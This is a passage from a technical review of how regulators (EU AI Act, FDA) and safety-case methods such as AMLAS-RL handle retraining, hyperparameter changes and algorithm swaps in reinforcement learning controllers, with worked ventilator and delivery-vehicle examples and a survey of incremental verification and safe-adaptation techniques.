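The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning in service. Changes to their "algorithm" and performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. A reinforcement learning developer could misread "algorithm" here, because the recital describes automatic adaptation. That includes shifts in a policy's parameters as it learns, but does not obviously include an engineer replacing PPO with another learning algorithm. The engineer would have to rely on the general condition in Article 3(23), which exempts any planned change, whether or not the system keeps learning.

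Neither text specifies how precise the plan must be. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how precise the plan must be. He reports that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

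One of Schnurr's examples of an unclear case closely resembles a hyperparameter edit. A company uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and its staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. In another example, the company retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

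The test does not apply to every controller. Article 2(2) excludes products under the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, such as aircraft and road vehicles, from most of the Act, including the requirements used to judge whether a modification is substantial. For products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit those requirements where the product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. If it limits them, fewer changes would count as substantial. General-purpose models have separate duties.

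Providers also have more time to comply than the Act first gave them. Schnurr describes a delay of the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new marketing submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance, together with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. The December 2024 edition has the same three parts and describes them in detail. The plan is optional, as agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A manufacturer without one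 can still make a new submission for each significant change.

**Description of modifications.** The first part lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the expected performance afterwards. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. "Set the discount factor between 0.98 and 0.995 to shorten response times" could meet that standard, but "tune the hyperparameters as needed" is too vague.

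The manufacturer also states how often changes will happen, whether every device will get the same changes, and whether software or a person will make them. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests boundaries on how much an update may change the device. A controller that keeps learning after release would need such boundaries.

The second part, the **modification protocol**, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. The FDA explicitly lists training hyperparameters under retraining and asks the manufacturer to justify each change to them. The acceptance criteria are fixed in advance. If the new version misses them because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version.

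The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose the protocol allows a loss of up to one percentage point in success rate and each update loses 0.8. Every update then passes when compared with the version before it, but the second is 1.6 points below the original and fails that comparison. The protocol also has to check specifications that the change was not meant to alter, and for a reinforcement learning system these should include its safety properties.

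**Impact assessment.** The third part covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, the effect of each change on the others, and the combined effect of all of them. In reinforcement learning, two changes that don't alter the best policy separately can alter it together. Suppose the delivery vehicle that chooses between a safe route and a risky shortcut originally had a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash penalty of 1.5. The best policy takes the safe route, and still does if the developer lowers only the discount factor to 0.98 or only the penalty to 1. If the developer makes both changes, the best policy takes the shortcut and crashes on one trip in 20.

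Changing one device can also affect others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients before surgery, and other vendors' products use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its software under a change control plan and makes it more accurate. The other products, though unchanged, may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider a device's other functions and hardware, and whether it needs validation alongside connected equipment, but a manufacturer cannot easily retest another company's product.

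A manufacturer must also make a listed change in the way the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings for a specific group of patients. The company needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the basis for judging whether an answer is correct) from the one in the protocol. Under US law, a device that departs from its authorized plan is generally considered adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

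### Whether a plan can include a new learning algorithm

The FDA's wording could cover a new learning algorithm. Its list of what a manufacturer might modify during retraining includes loss functions, "optimization methods and criteria", architecture and hyperparameters. In its plan, the manufacturer could name the replacement algorithm, explain the reason for the change, keep the states, actions and reward fixed, and set the tests the new policy has to pass. The FDA would not accept a plan to adopt whatever algorithm performs best next year, because it could not judge the risks of an unnamed method.

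Even so, the FDA seems unlikely to approve such a plan routinely. The 2024 edition describes planned changes to six hypothetical products. These changes add training data, extend the product to new cameras or X-ray machines, or make it faster, but none replaces a learning algorithm. The FDA also warns that some modifications may be unsuitable for a plan, whatever the device, and urges manufacturers to discuss a draft with it before submitting.

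The guidance also fits reinforcement learning poorly because most of its examples are programs that classify or predict, which a manufacturer can check against stored cases with known answers. A controller's actions change what happens next, so stored cases cannot fully show what a new policy would do to a patient. The FDA asks manufacturers whether testing on a database is enough for the risks of a given change. For a new reinforcement learning algorithm it usually wouldn't be, and the plan would need simulation or supervised trials, which the manufacturer would have to design before the new policy exists.

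### A ventilator controller under the three approaches

Suppose a reinforcement learning controller sets the air pressure on a hospital ventilator every ten minutes, without waiting for a clinician. It starts from a policy trained with PPO in simulation and keeps adapting to each patient, within limits that the original approval covered. Higher pressure raises the patient's oxygen level at once but may injure the lungs. In this example, the injury shows up a day later, which is 144 decisions later.

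The developer lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 so that the controller reacts faster to falling oxygen. The penalty for an injury a day away now counts for about 5% of its full size instead of 24%, so the controller's incentive to hold the pressure down is much weaker. Later the developer replaces PPO with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience.

The ventilator is outside the air transport scheme, but its severity scale carries over. A failure could kill a patient, which suggests level B.

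| Approach | Lower discount factor | New learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, level B | Full certification, if core modifications count at least as much as retraining | Full certification, on the same reading |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the first one planned for it; otherwise the result depends on whether compliance is affected | Same test, but harder to pass |
| FDA | No new submission if the plan lists it and the new version passes the tests; otherwise probably a new submission | No new submission only if the plan names the algorithm and its tests |

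Under the AI Act, the exception for learning systems covers the controller's automatic adaptation to each patient. The new discount factor is the developer's decision, so the original assessment must have covered it separately. If it did not, the developer would have to show that the new setting does not affect compliance. That would be difficult unless tests showed no rise in lung injuries, because the change weakens the controller's incentive to protect the lungs.

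Whether the FDA route catches the extra injuries depends on what the protocol measures. If the tests record oxygen levels over the first six hours, the new policy will probably pass and look better than the old one. A protocol that follows patients, or a realistic simulation of them, for several days could detect the injuries. The developer chooses those measurements when it writes the plan, so it must know by then that a lower discount factor raises the risk of delayed harm.

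This controller learns at the bedside, so its learning algorithm is part of the product. Replacing PPO with SAC could therefore count as a new software architecture, which Recital 128 gives as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The approved limits on adaptation may also have relied on PPO's restricted updates. SAC has no such restriction, so the developer would have to establish the limits again. If the policy were frozen, replacing the algorithm would matter less. The algorithm would stay in the developer's laboratory, and the ventilator would run the same software with different network weights, so the change might not count as a new architecture.

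### Whether every change should need a new approval

The level A rule, which requires a new certification after any change, is the most cautious. The best argument for it is that developers cannot tell from the size of an edit or the resulting score which safety properties still hold. In the navigation study, all 780 policies scored well, but only two passed every check. A rule without exceptions also stops a developer under commercial pressure from labelling a risky change as minor.

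Behdin and colleagues object that leaving a policy alone does not keep it safe. They give four reasons why conditions shift after release:

- The system's own decisions alter its surroundings. When Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, that driver is no longer available elsewhere.
- Conditions change by themselves, for example through wear, seasons or new regulations.
- People change what they want from the system, including its safety constraints.
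- Situations arise that training never contained.

Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. A fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance.

The claim applies only to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment and face an environment too complex to master in training. For example, further learning would not improve a checkers program that has already solved the game.

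Their objection identifies a real drawback of the cautious rule, because the old policy usually stays in service during the renewal. In an invented example, a fleet of delivery vehicles makes 10,000 trips a month. Its policy failed on one trip in 10,000 when it was approved, and wear adds 0.1 failures per 10,000 trips each month, so the rate is 2.2 after a year. Retraining would bring it back to 1. If renewal takes six months, the wait causes about seven extra failures.

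Releasing the retrained policy at once can also cause failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault that the renewal would have caught, and that this fault causes 100 failures a month until someone notices. The expected number of failures from the fault is five if someone notices after one month and ten if it takes two. The safer choice therefore depends on how fast conditions shift, how often retraining introduces a fault, and how quickly the developer would detect it. Without any wear, waiting would cause no extra failures and the cautious rule would be clearly better.

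The cautious rule also treats the old certificate as sound during the renewal, although the wear that prompted the update may already have broken the certificate's assumptions. The rule could lead a developer to leave a known fault unfixed, or to save up several changes for one renewal, which makes it harder to find the cause if something goes wrong.

The case for continual learning justifies only updates that respond to changing conditions, such as worn joints. It does not justify lowering the discount factor to get faster responses, or adopting a new algorithm because it earns more reward.

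The reward signal is also unreliable for detecting rare hazards. Friction affects every swing of the pendulum, so the reward soon reflects it. A crash that rarely happens has little effect on the reward, so a system could keep its reward high while losing the property that prevented the crash. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a learning system may treat rare, severe events as impossible and that a failing sensor can corrupt the signal.

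They also want something most regulators have not considered, which is for researchers to treat hyperparameter tuning as part of deployment and study systems that adjust their own settings as they learn. Such a system would make many small changes to its hyperparameters, so there would be no single edit to certify. An authority could only approve the rule for adjusting them and the range they may take. The AI Act's exception for learning systems and the FDA's boundaries on automatic changes both allow for this, provided the developer has tested the whole range and the combinations within it.

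For most systems, advance approval is a reasonable compromise for retraining and for hyperparameter changes within a tested range. A new algorithm should go through full renewal unless the approved plan specified both the algorithm and its tests. The developer can also reduce the harm from waiting by using a fallback policy during the renewal. In the delivery example, a simpler policy that drives slowly on the worst-affected routes could prevent some of the seven extra failures without putting an unexamined policy on the road.

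## Finding which parts of the safety argument no longer hold

The developer of a changed system has to decide which of the old evidence still applies, whether or not the law requires a new approval. Developers who judge each document separately tend to miss indirect effects of the change. These are easier to find if the safety case records what each piece of evidence supports and which assumptions it depends on.

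### How a safety case is built

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. Many safety cases also state context and assumptions separately. For the delivery vehicle, the five parts could look like this:

- A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the vehicle collides on at most 10% of its missions".
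- Evidence is factual material that supports a claim, such as the record of 500 test missions.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because the missions were random, numerous and similar to real ones.
- Context fixes what the claim is about, for example this vehicle in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones.
- An assumption is a claim that the developer accepts without support, for example that the real wheels respond as the simulated ones do.

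The top claim, that the vehicle is safe enough to make deliveries, is too broad to test, so the developer breaks it down into claims narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Safety engineers often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that uses one kind of arrow to link a claim to its support and another to link it to its context.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only while its context still applies. A change can therefore break an argument without altering any evidence. After retraining, the 500 test missions still accurately record how the old policy drove, but the claim is now about the new one.

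A mechanical check could miss that the old test results came from the earlier policy. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, treats an argument as valid if every claim is supported by evidence drawn from factual, objective data. The old results are factual and objective, so a careless reviewer could accept them. The developer can prevent this by writing the exact policy version and training configuration into the context of every claim about behaviour.

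### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe how to trace a change through such a diagram. Their discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce had shown that indirect effects were hard to find, partly because many safety cases left their assumptions unwritten. The method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has happened which could make the safety case wrong.
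2. Mark the requirement, evidence or context that it directly affects.
3. Follow the arrows to find everything that depends on the marked item.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

The safety researcher Cârlan notes that UL 4600 and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also treat finding which parts of a safety case no longer hold as a separate step from updating the case.

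If a piece of evidence comes into doubt, so do the claims above it that rely on it. A change to a claim's context spreads further, because all the claims and evidence beneath that claim share the context. The policy version is part of the context for almost every claim about how the vehicle drives, so changing it puts a large part of the diagram in doubt.

A marked item may or may not still hold, so an engineer has to examine each one and decide whether the change affects it. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason whenever the engineer decides that it does not, so that a later reader can check the decision.

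Their main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. Someone then finds a fault in the analysis tool. The analysis no longer supports the claim, but the tests still do, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected tool and, if the worst case is now 2.9 seconds, update the figure.

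Independent kinds of evidence and a wide safety margin protected the reactor's safety case, but they give little protection when a new policy is deployed. The fault in the tool left the reactor's software unchanged, so the test results still applied to it. Retraining replaces the network, so all the evidence about the old network's behaviour stops applying at once, however varied it was. The safety margin is also unknown, because the old policy's collision rate doesn't show how close the new one comes to the limit.

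This also affects when the repair must happen. Kelly and McDermid allow engineers to accept a weaker argument for a while, or to delay repairs and make several at once. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, rules out an invalid argument at any point after deployment. The two positions are compatible in the reactor example because the remaining tests still support the claim. After retraining, there may be no evidence left about the policy's behaviour, so the developer should finish the repair before the new policy enters service.

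The three basic ways to repair an argument are to relax the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. If the new vehicle collides on 12% of missions, the developer could raise the limit, keep the vehicle away from crowded areas or run more tests in case 12% overestimates the true rate. Raising the limit is hard to justify unless the hazard analysis supports the higher figure independently of the new result. A repair can also invalidate more of the argument. If the developer increases the crash penalty and retrains, that produces another new policy, and the developer has to start the tests again.

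Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the diagram in their method shows how evidence supports claims, but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. In their example, an analysis of component failures supplies the figures for a separate calculation of system failure, so changing the analysis also changes the calculation, although no arrow joins them. The developer has to record these links elsewhere.

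Software can help with the tracing. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tagging the argument and expressing each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find evidence that a change has invalidated. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) trace changes in a pedestrian detector's inputs to its datasets and performance requirements. These tools were designed around vision systems, and a query can find only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. People also still have to sort the results. For example, one method reviewed in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) relies on manual inspection to remove false alarms.

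### What depends on the algorithm in AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues' method for building a safety case, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Both methods have six stages, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

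Stage 1 sets the safety requirements for the learning component. These must not depend on a particular technology, so a new algorithm should not affect them. For example, the delivery vehicle is limited to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones because a hazard study found that a total of about 20 could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions are limited partly to protect the staff who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

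In Stage 2, the team translates these requirements into a form the engineers can use for training. The vehicle's requirements needed no translation, because the policy controls all of its movement. The team also notes which requirements conflict with reaching the goal, since the engineers may want to handle those as penalties or as a separate cost with a limit. The requirements should still hold under a new algorithm, but the choice between penalties and a separate cost may have to change.

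Stage 3 is where AMLAS-RL differs most from the original method. A supervised learning team would assemble datasets here, but a reinforcement learning system generates its own data as it acts. The team therefore writes a training plan and two test plans, along with requirements for the data and a justification of them. Some of this material depends on the algorithm:

- The accuracy of the simulator does not depend on it.
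- The claim that training visits rare situations often enough does, because the exploration settings affect where the vehicle goes.
- The training plan does too. The team chose the number of practice runs from past experience and let each one last up to 500 timesteps, twice the vehicle's energy limit, to give it time to explore.
- The test plans need not, as long as they describe missions and pass marks rather than the habits of one policy.

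Stage 4 produces the policy, the developers' own test results and a log of design decisions, all of which depend on the algorithm and the hyperparameters. The vehicle's developers used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They said they chose it because it suits continuous states and actions. In AMLAS, the log supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate, so even a new learning rate needs a new entry that gives the reason.

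Stage 5 checks the finished policy, so its results also apply only to that policy. Besides running test missions, the verification team built a simplified mathematical model of a mission. Each state in the model records the energy left, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, at its goal or in a collision. The team used 5,000 simulated missions to estimate the probability of moving between states. From these probabilities, a program called PRISM calculated a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal in time and a 5.8% chance of a collision.

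The calculation is exact, but its probabilities come from the old policy's driving, so it is no more reusable than the test missions. A team that repeats it should check the formulas, because the printed versions swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding.

In stage 6, the team tests the policy in the complete system and logs its errors. The log has to cover sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. The results depend on the policy and the equipment around it. Paterson and colleagues say this stage applies again whenever the developer updates the component.

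A system that keeps learning in service needs a different kind of safety argument. Bragg and Habli base theirs on claims that the system is in a safe configuration, can move safely to another one, and can otherwise reach a fail-safe state. Changing the learning algorithm directly affects the claim about moving safely between configurations. The claim about the fail-safe state may still hold if a separate component is responsible for reaching that state.

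### An illustration with a new algorithm and a longer action interval

The real case study ended with the vehicle failing its targeted tests. For this invented example, suppose a later version passed every check and entered service. It chooses new wheel speeds every 0.1 seconds (one timestep) and drives at up to 0.5 metres per second.

The developers then replace DDPG with SAC, the algorithm from the ventilator example. They also lengthen the action interval, the time between decisions, to 0.2 seconds to save computing power. The new policy appears to reach its goal as often as the old one.

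The longer interval affects several parts of the safety case because they count timesteps. The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones used to mean 2 seconds and now means 4. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and used one per timestep at the old interval, so its battery lasts 25 seconds. If the simulator still subtracts one unit per decision, the simulated battery lasts 50 seconds. A 30-second mission would then count as a success, although the real vehicle would have stopped before the end.

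The change also halves the total penalty for taking a shortcut through an unsafe zone, even though the reward function is the same. The penalty is 0.1 points per timestep, so the agent used to lose 20 × 0.1 = 2 points for a 2-second crossing and now loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. The points for getting closer to the goal add up to the same total whatever the timestep length.

The discount factor has the same problem. If it stays at 0.99 per timestep, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 61% of its value instead of 37%. To keep the old balance, the developers would have to lower the discount factor to about 0.98 and double the unsafe-zone penalty to 0.2.

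In the table, "rerun" means the developers can keep the method but need new results, and "void" means they have to redesign the item.

| Item in the safety case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Still valid | The hazards come from the task, but a review should check whether slower reactions add any. |
| Limits on success and collisions | Still valid | Both apply to whole missions. |
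| Limit on time in unsafe zones | Void | Twenty timesteps now last 4 seconds, so the limit should be 10. |
| Simulator validation | Rerun | The physics is the same, but the energy count and collision checks have to work at the new interval. |
| Reward rationale | Void | Crossing an unsafe zone now costs half as much. |
| Training plan and reasons for the settings | Void | They reflect the team's experience with DDPG. |
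| Random test missions | Rerun | The plan still fits the task, but the results describe the old policy. |
| Mathematical model of a mission | Rerun | Its probabilities come from the old policy's missions. |
| Test scenarios based on past failures | Void | They target the old policy's weaknesses. |
| Monitor threshold | Void | The team tuned it to the old policy and set it in timesteps. |
| Tests in the complete system | Rerun | A different network now controls the same equipment at a different rate. |

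The unsafe-zone limit, the simulator validation and the reward rationale would all have stayed valid if the developers had changed only the algorithm. If they had changed only the learning rate, they might also have kept most of the training plan, but everything that describes the policy's behaviour would have needed the same attention as after a change of algorithm.

### Dependencies that are easy to miss

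Tests based on past failures can make a new policy look much safer than it is. Suppose the old policy collided on 5% of random missions and the team saved 100 of those failures as a test set. A new policy that also collides on 5% of missions, but in unrelated situations, would fail only about five of the saved ones. It would seem 20 times safer than the old policy even though both collide equally often. The saved missions can still show whether old faults have returned, but the team also has to look for the new policy's own failures.

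The same test can also become harder. The targeted tests start the vehicle as close as 0.2 metres from the obstacle. If that distance is measured from the obstacle's centre and the obstacle has a radius of 0.1 metres, a vehicle driving straight at it has 0.1 metres to travel before it hits. At full speed, the vehicle used to have time for two decisions in that distance and now has time for one, so a higher failure rate would not by itself show that SAC is worse than DDPG.

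The two algorithms also choose actions differently. A DDPG policy always takes the same action for the same sensor readings. SAC trains a policy that picks actions partly at random, and developers often switch the randomness off in service. If they leave it on, passing a saved scenario once no longer shows that the vehicle would pass it every time.

Monitors are easy to overlook because they are separate from the policy. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) derives monitors from the safety case by identifying which changes would invalidate its evidence, context or assumptions. It also suggests watching for events that tend to come before accidents, such as frequent emergency stops, though these events can be specific to one policy.

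Suppose the old policy usually turned back and forth before a collision, so the team set a monitor to stop the vehicle after 10 timesteps of such turning. With the new timestep length, the monitor waits 2 seconds instead of 1. Changing the threshold to 5 timesteps would restore the 1-second delay, but it wouldn't help if the new policy drives into obstacles without turning back and forth first.

A badly set monitor can also cause false alarms. Kelly and McDermid describe how train drivers who hear a warning too often may start cancelling it by reflex. If the new vehicle often triggers the monitor by turning back and forth harmlessly, its operators could learn to ignore the alarm in the same way. The assumption that operators respond to alarms would then be false, even though nobody had changed the alarm or the operators' instructions.

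Items with the verdict "still valid" deserve some suspicion for the same reason. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be wrong, or even writing a counter-case that tries to refute it. For the hazard list, one defeater is that slower reactions could create a hazard nobody has considered. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that the original analysis had missed.

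Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that changes to a machine learning component are hard to trace to individual requirements. They advise compensating with extra tests, including regression tests, which check that performance has not fallen since the previous version.

### Whether reassessment can be proportionate to the change

Repeating all this work after every update takes a lot of effort. Picardi and colleagues describe full reassessment as current practice and propose a lighter approach, which they call transfer assurance. The team would keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest, and the effort would depend on how much the model changed.

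The process begins with the original safety case and its monitors. When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model, people analyse the change. This analysis requires human judgement, and they record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they do retrain it, they plan the training and reassessment together to affect as little of the safety case as possible. They then repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS and create new monitors where necessary.

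The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a network fixed and train the others. For example, if an image classifier has to recognise a new subclass of objects, the developers would justify the new images and labels but might not need to re-examine the old data or the fixed layers.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Keeping layers fixed doesn't solve this. Suppose the vehicle's first layers summarise its 48 sensor readings and the last layer converts the summary into wheel speeds. Retraining only the last layer could change the speeds in every situation, so the evidence about the vehicle's driving would no longer hold, even though the evidence about the summary still would.

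The problem is worse in reinforcement learning because a new learning rate changes how the vehicle drives during training, which changes the data that the algorithm learns from next. In supervised learning, the training data would stay the same. Replacing the algorithm usually means training a new network from the start, so there may be no fixed layers.

Picardi and colleagues wrote about new training data and left reinforcement learning for future work. They also said they did not yet have a strategy for partially re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning and continuous assurance among planned extensions of AMLAS.

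Transfer assurance is convincing for the parts of a safety case that do not depend on the policy, but much less convincing for the policy's behaviour. For example, a developer who changes only the learning rate has no reason to repeat the hazard analysis or revalidate the simulator.

How much this matters depends on how hard the tests are to repeat. The vehicle's tests and mathematical model used 6,750 simulated missions in total. Each lasted no more than 25 seconds, so together they represent less than 47 hours of driving, and a simulator can usually run faster than real time. Repeating them would be easy. Running as many trials with a physical robot would be a considerable burden, and with patients it would probably be impossible.

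A small change in behaviour does justify less testing in one situation. Suppose a robot can only move forward, turn left or turn right, and neither its old nor its new policy acts at random. The team replays 1,000 recorded missions of the old policy and checks which move the new policy would have chosen at each step. The two policies agree at every step on 970 missions, so the new policy would have driven those missions identically. Even if it crashed on all of the other 30, its collision rate would be at most 3 percentage points higher, apart from sampling error. If the old policy collided on 5% of missions, the new one would collide on at most 8%, which is within a limit of 10%.

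The comparison works only if the new policy makes exactly the same choices as the old one on nearly every mission. The delivery vehicle's wheel speeds can take any value within a range, so the two policies would differ at least slightly at almost every step, and the team would have to test the new one in full.

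## Which proofs and run-time safeguards survive the change

A safety case may contain test results, a mathematical proof about the trained network, a theorem about the training method, or a separate component that blocks unsafe actions in service. Test results and proofs about a particular network stop applying when the developer retrains. But a component that checks speeds and distances can work with any policy, as long as the units and the timing stay the same.

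### Proofs about one network

*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a typical safety property for a small robot. The robot's network receives five distance readings, scaled between 0 and 1, and two numbers for the target's position. The property requires "forward" to score lower than both turns whenever the reading straight ahead is at most 0.05, its two neighbours are between 0.03 and 0.08, and the outer two are at least 0.95.

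No test can try every input in that region, so a verifier works with ranges. It calculates the smallest lead that the turns could have over "forward" anywhere in the region, and the property holds if that lead is positive. Most of the neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier has to estimate the neuron's effect, and the estimate may be too pessimistic to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem and checks the positive and negative cases separately. Thirty undecided neurons would give about a billion combinations, so a practical verifier has to finish with far fewer splits.

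*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows the process on a network with four ReLUs. The verifier needed a bound of at least zero, but its first bound was −7. After four splits, it had calculated nine bounds and divided the problem into five cases. The bound for each case was at least zero, which completed the proof.

That proof no longer applies once another training step changes the parameters, but the division into cases may still be useful. The five cases together cover every input, so proving each one for the updated network proves the whole property again. In the example, this takes five calculations instead of nine, and only three once the method drops the splits that had helped least. If the verifier can't prove a case, it splits the case further or finds a real violation.

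Ugare and colleagues tested the method mainly on networks whose parameters they had rounded to save memory. It was 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. When they changed every parameter at random by 2%, the method was faster on all five networks tested, by factors of 1.29 to 1.97. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a related method also cannot reuse many of the old results after a large modification.

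A developer may save some proof work by continuing training from the old parameters with a lower learning rate, but should expect to save none when training a new network from random parameters, even with the same algorithm. The old proof's division into cases refers to individual neurons, so it doesn't apply to a network with a different design.

In one situation the proof itself survives. Suppose only the last layer changes and the old proof had some slack, meaning that its worst bound was above what it needed. Ugare and colleagues prove that the property still holds if the size of the change is at most

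slack / (‖C‖ × η),

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes, ‖C‖ is the length of the vector that defines the comparison between outputs, and η is the largest signal that can enter the last layer. For a comparison of two action scores, ‖C‖ is √2. With a slack of 2 and an η of 20, the limit is about 0.07, so a last layer with 48 parameters could change each of them by 0.01 without a new proof.

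In other cases, the network stays the same but the property has to change. The robot's property uses 0.05 because a greater distance prevents a collision at the robot's top speed. If the developer makes the robot faster, the old proof is still correct, but the distance in it is too short. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) addresses this case by reusing combinations of splits that an earlier query on the same network ruled out.

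Network size still limits verification. The networks in Ugare and colleagues' tests had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, and many checks ran out of time even on the much smaller navigation policies. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli found verification too slow to use during training, so they checked 10,000 random points per property instead, which can miss a rare violation.

### Guarantees from the training method

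A theorem about a training method can outlast a retraining, but its conditions often include the very settings that a developer wants to change.

One example is SPoRt, which *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) compares with its own method. SPoRt starts from a base policy with a known limit on its failure probability and restricts the new policy to being at most α times as likely as the base policy to choose any action at each step. Any particular mission of T steps is then at most αᵀ times as likely under the new policy, so the new policy's failure probability is at most αᵀ times the old limit.

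Suppose the old limit was 0.1% and a mission lasts 100 steps. With α at 1.01, the new limit is 0.27%, which may be acceptable. Raising α to 1.05 gives the new policy more freedom to improve, but raises the limit to 13%. Halving the time between decisions doubles the mission to 200 steps, which raises the limit at α = 1.01 to 0.73%. The theorem is still true in each case, but it no longer supports the number in the safety case.

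If a system uses a constraint multiplier, changing the learning rate can break the conditions of the convergence proof without causing an error message. Anisimov and colleagues write that CPO and similar methods keep a policy close to its cost limit only on the task it is being trained for, so the methods' guarantees do not cover later training on a different task.

Replacing the algorithm removes this kind of guarantee unless the new algorithm has a theorem of its own. If it does, the developer has to check the conditions of that theorem from the beginning.

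### SafeAdapt: a safe region around the old policy

SafeAdapt avoids much of this dependence by certifying a region of parameters before the next training run begins. Any policy in that region is safe in a defined sense, regardless of how training reached it.

The method needs a rule that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. On a frozen lake, for example, moving right is unsafe if there is a hole to the right. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The method lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions, and counts a policy as safe if its most probable action in each of these states is a safe one.

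Requiring the most probable action to be safe is hard to optimise directly, because a tiny change in a parameter can change which action is most probable. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.

With four actions, three of them safe, the threshold is 3/4. If the safe actions have a total probability above 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe action then has less than 0.25, so it cannot be the top choice. The same threshold also works in a critical state with only one or two safe actions, where 1/2 or 2/3, respectively, would be enough.

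A policy can be safe without meeting the threshold. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of one safe action with a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions with 0.1875 each. The safe action is the most probable, although its probability is below 0.5, the threshold for one safe action.

The method still needs the threshold, because raising the total probability of safe actions can make a policy worse. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the most probable action is safe. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most probable.

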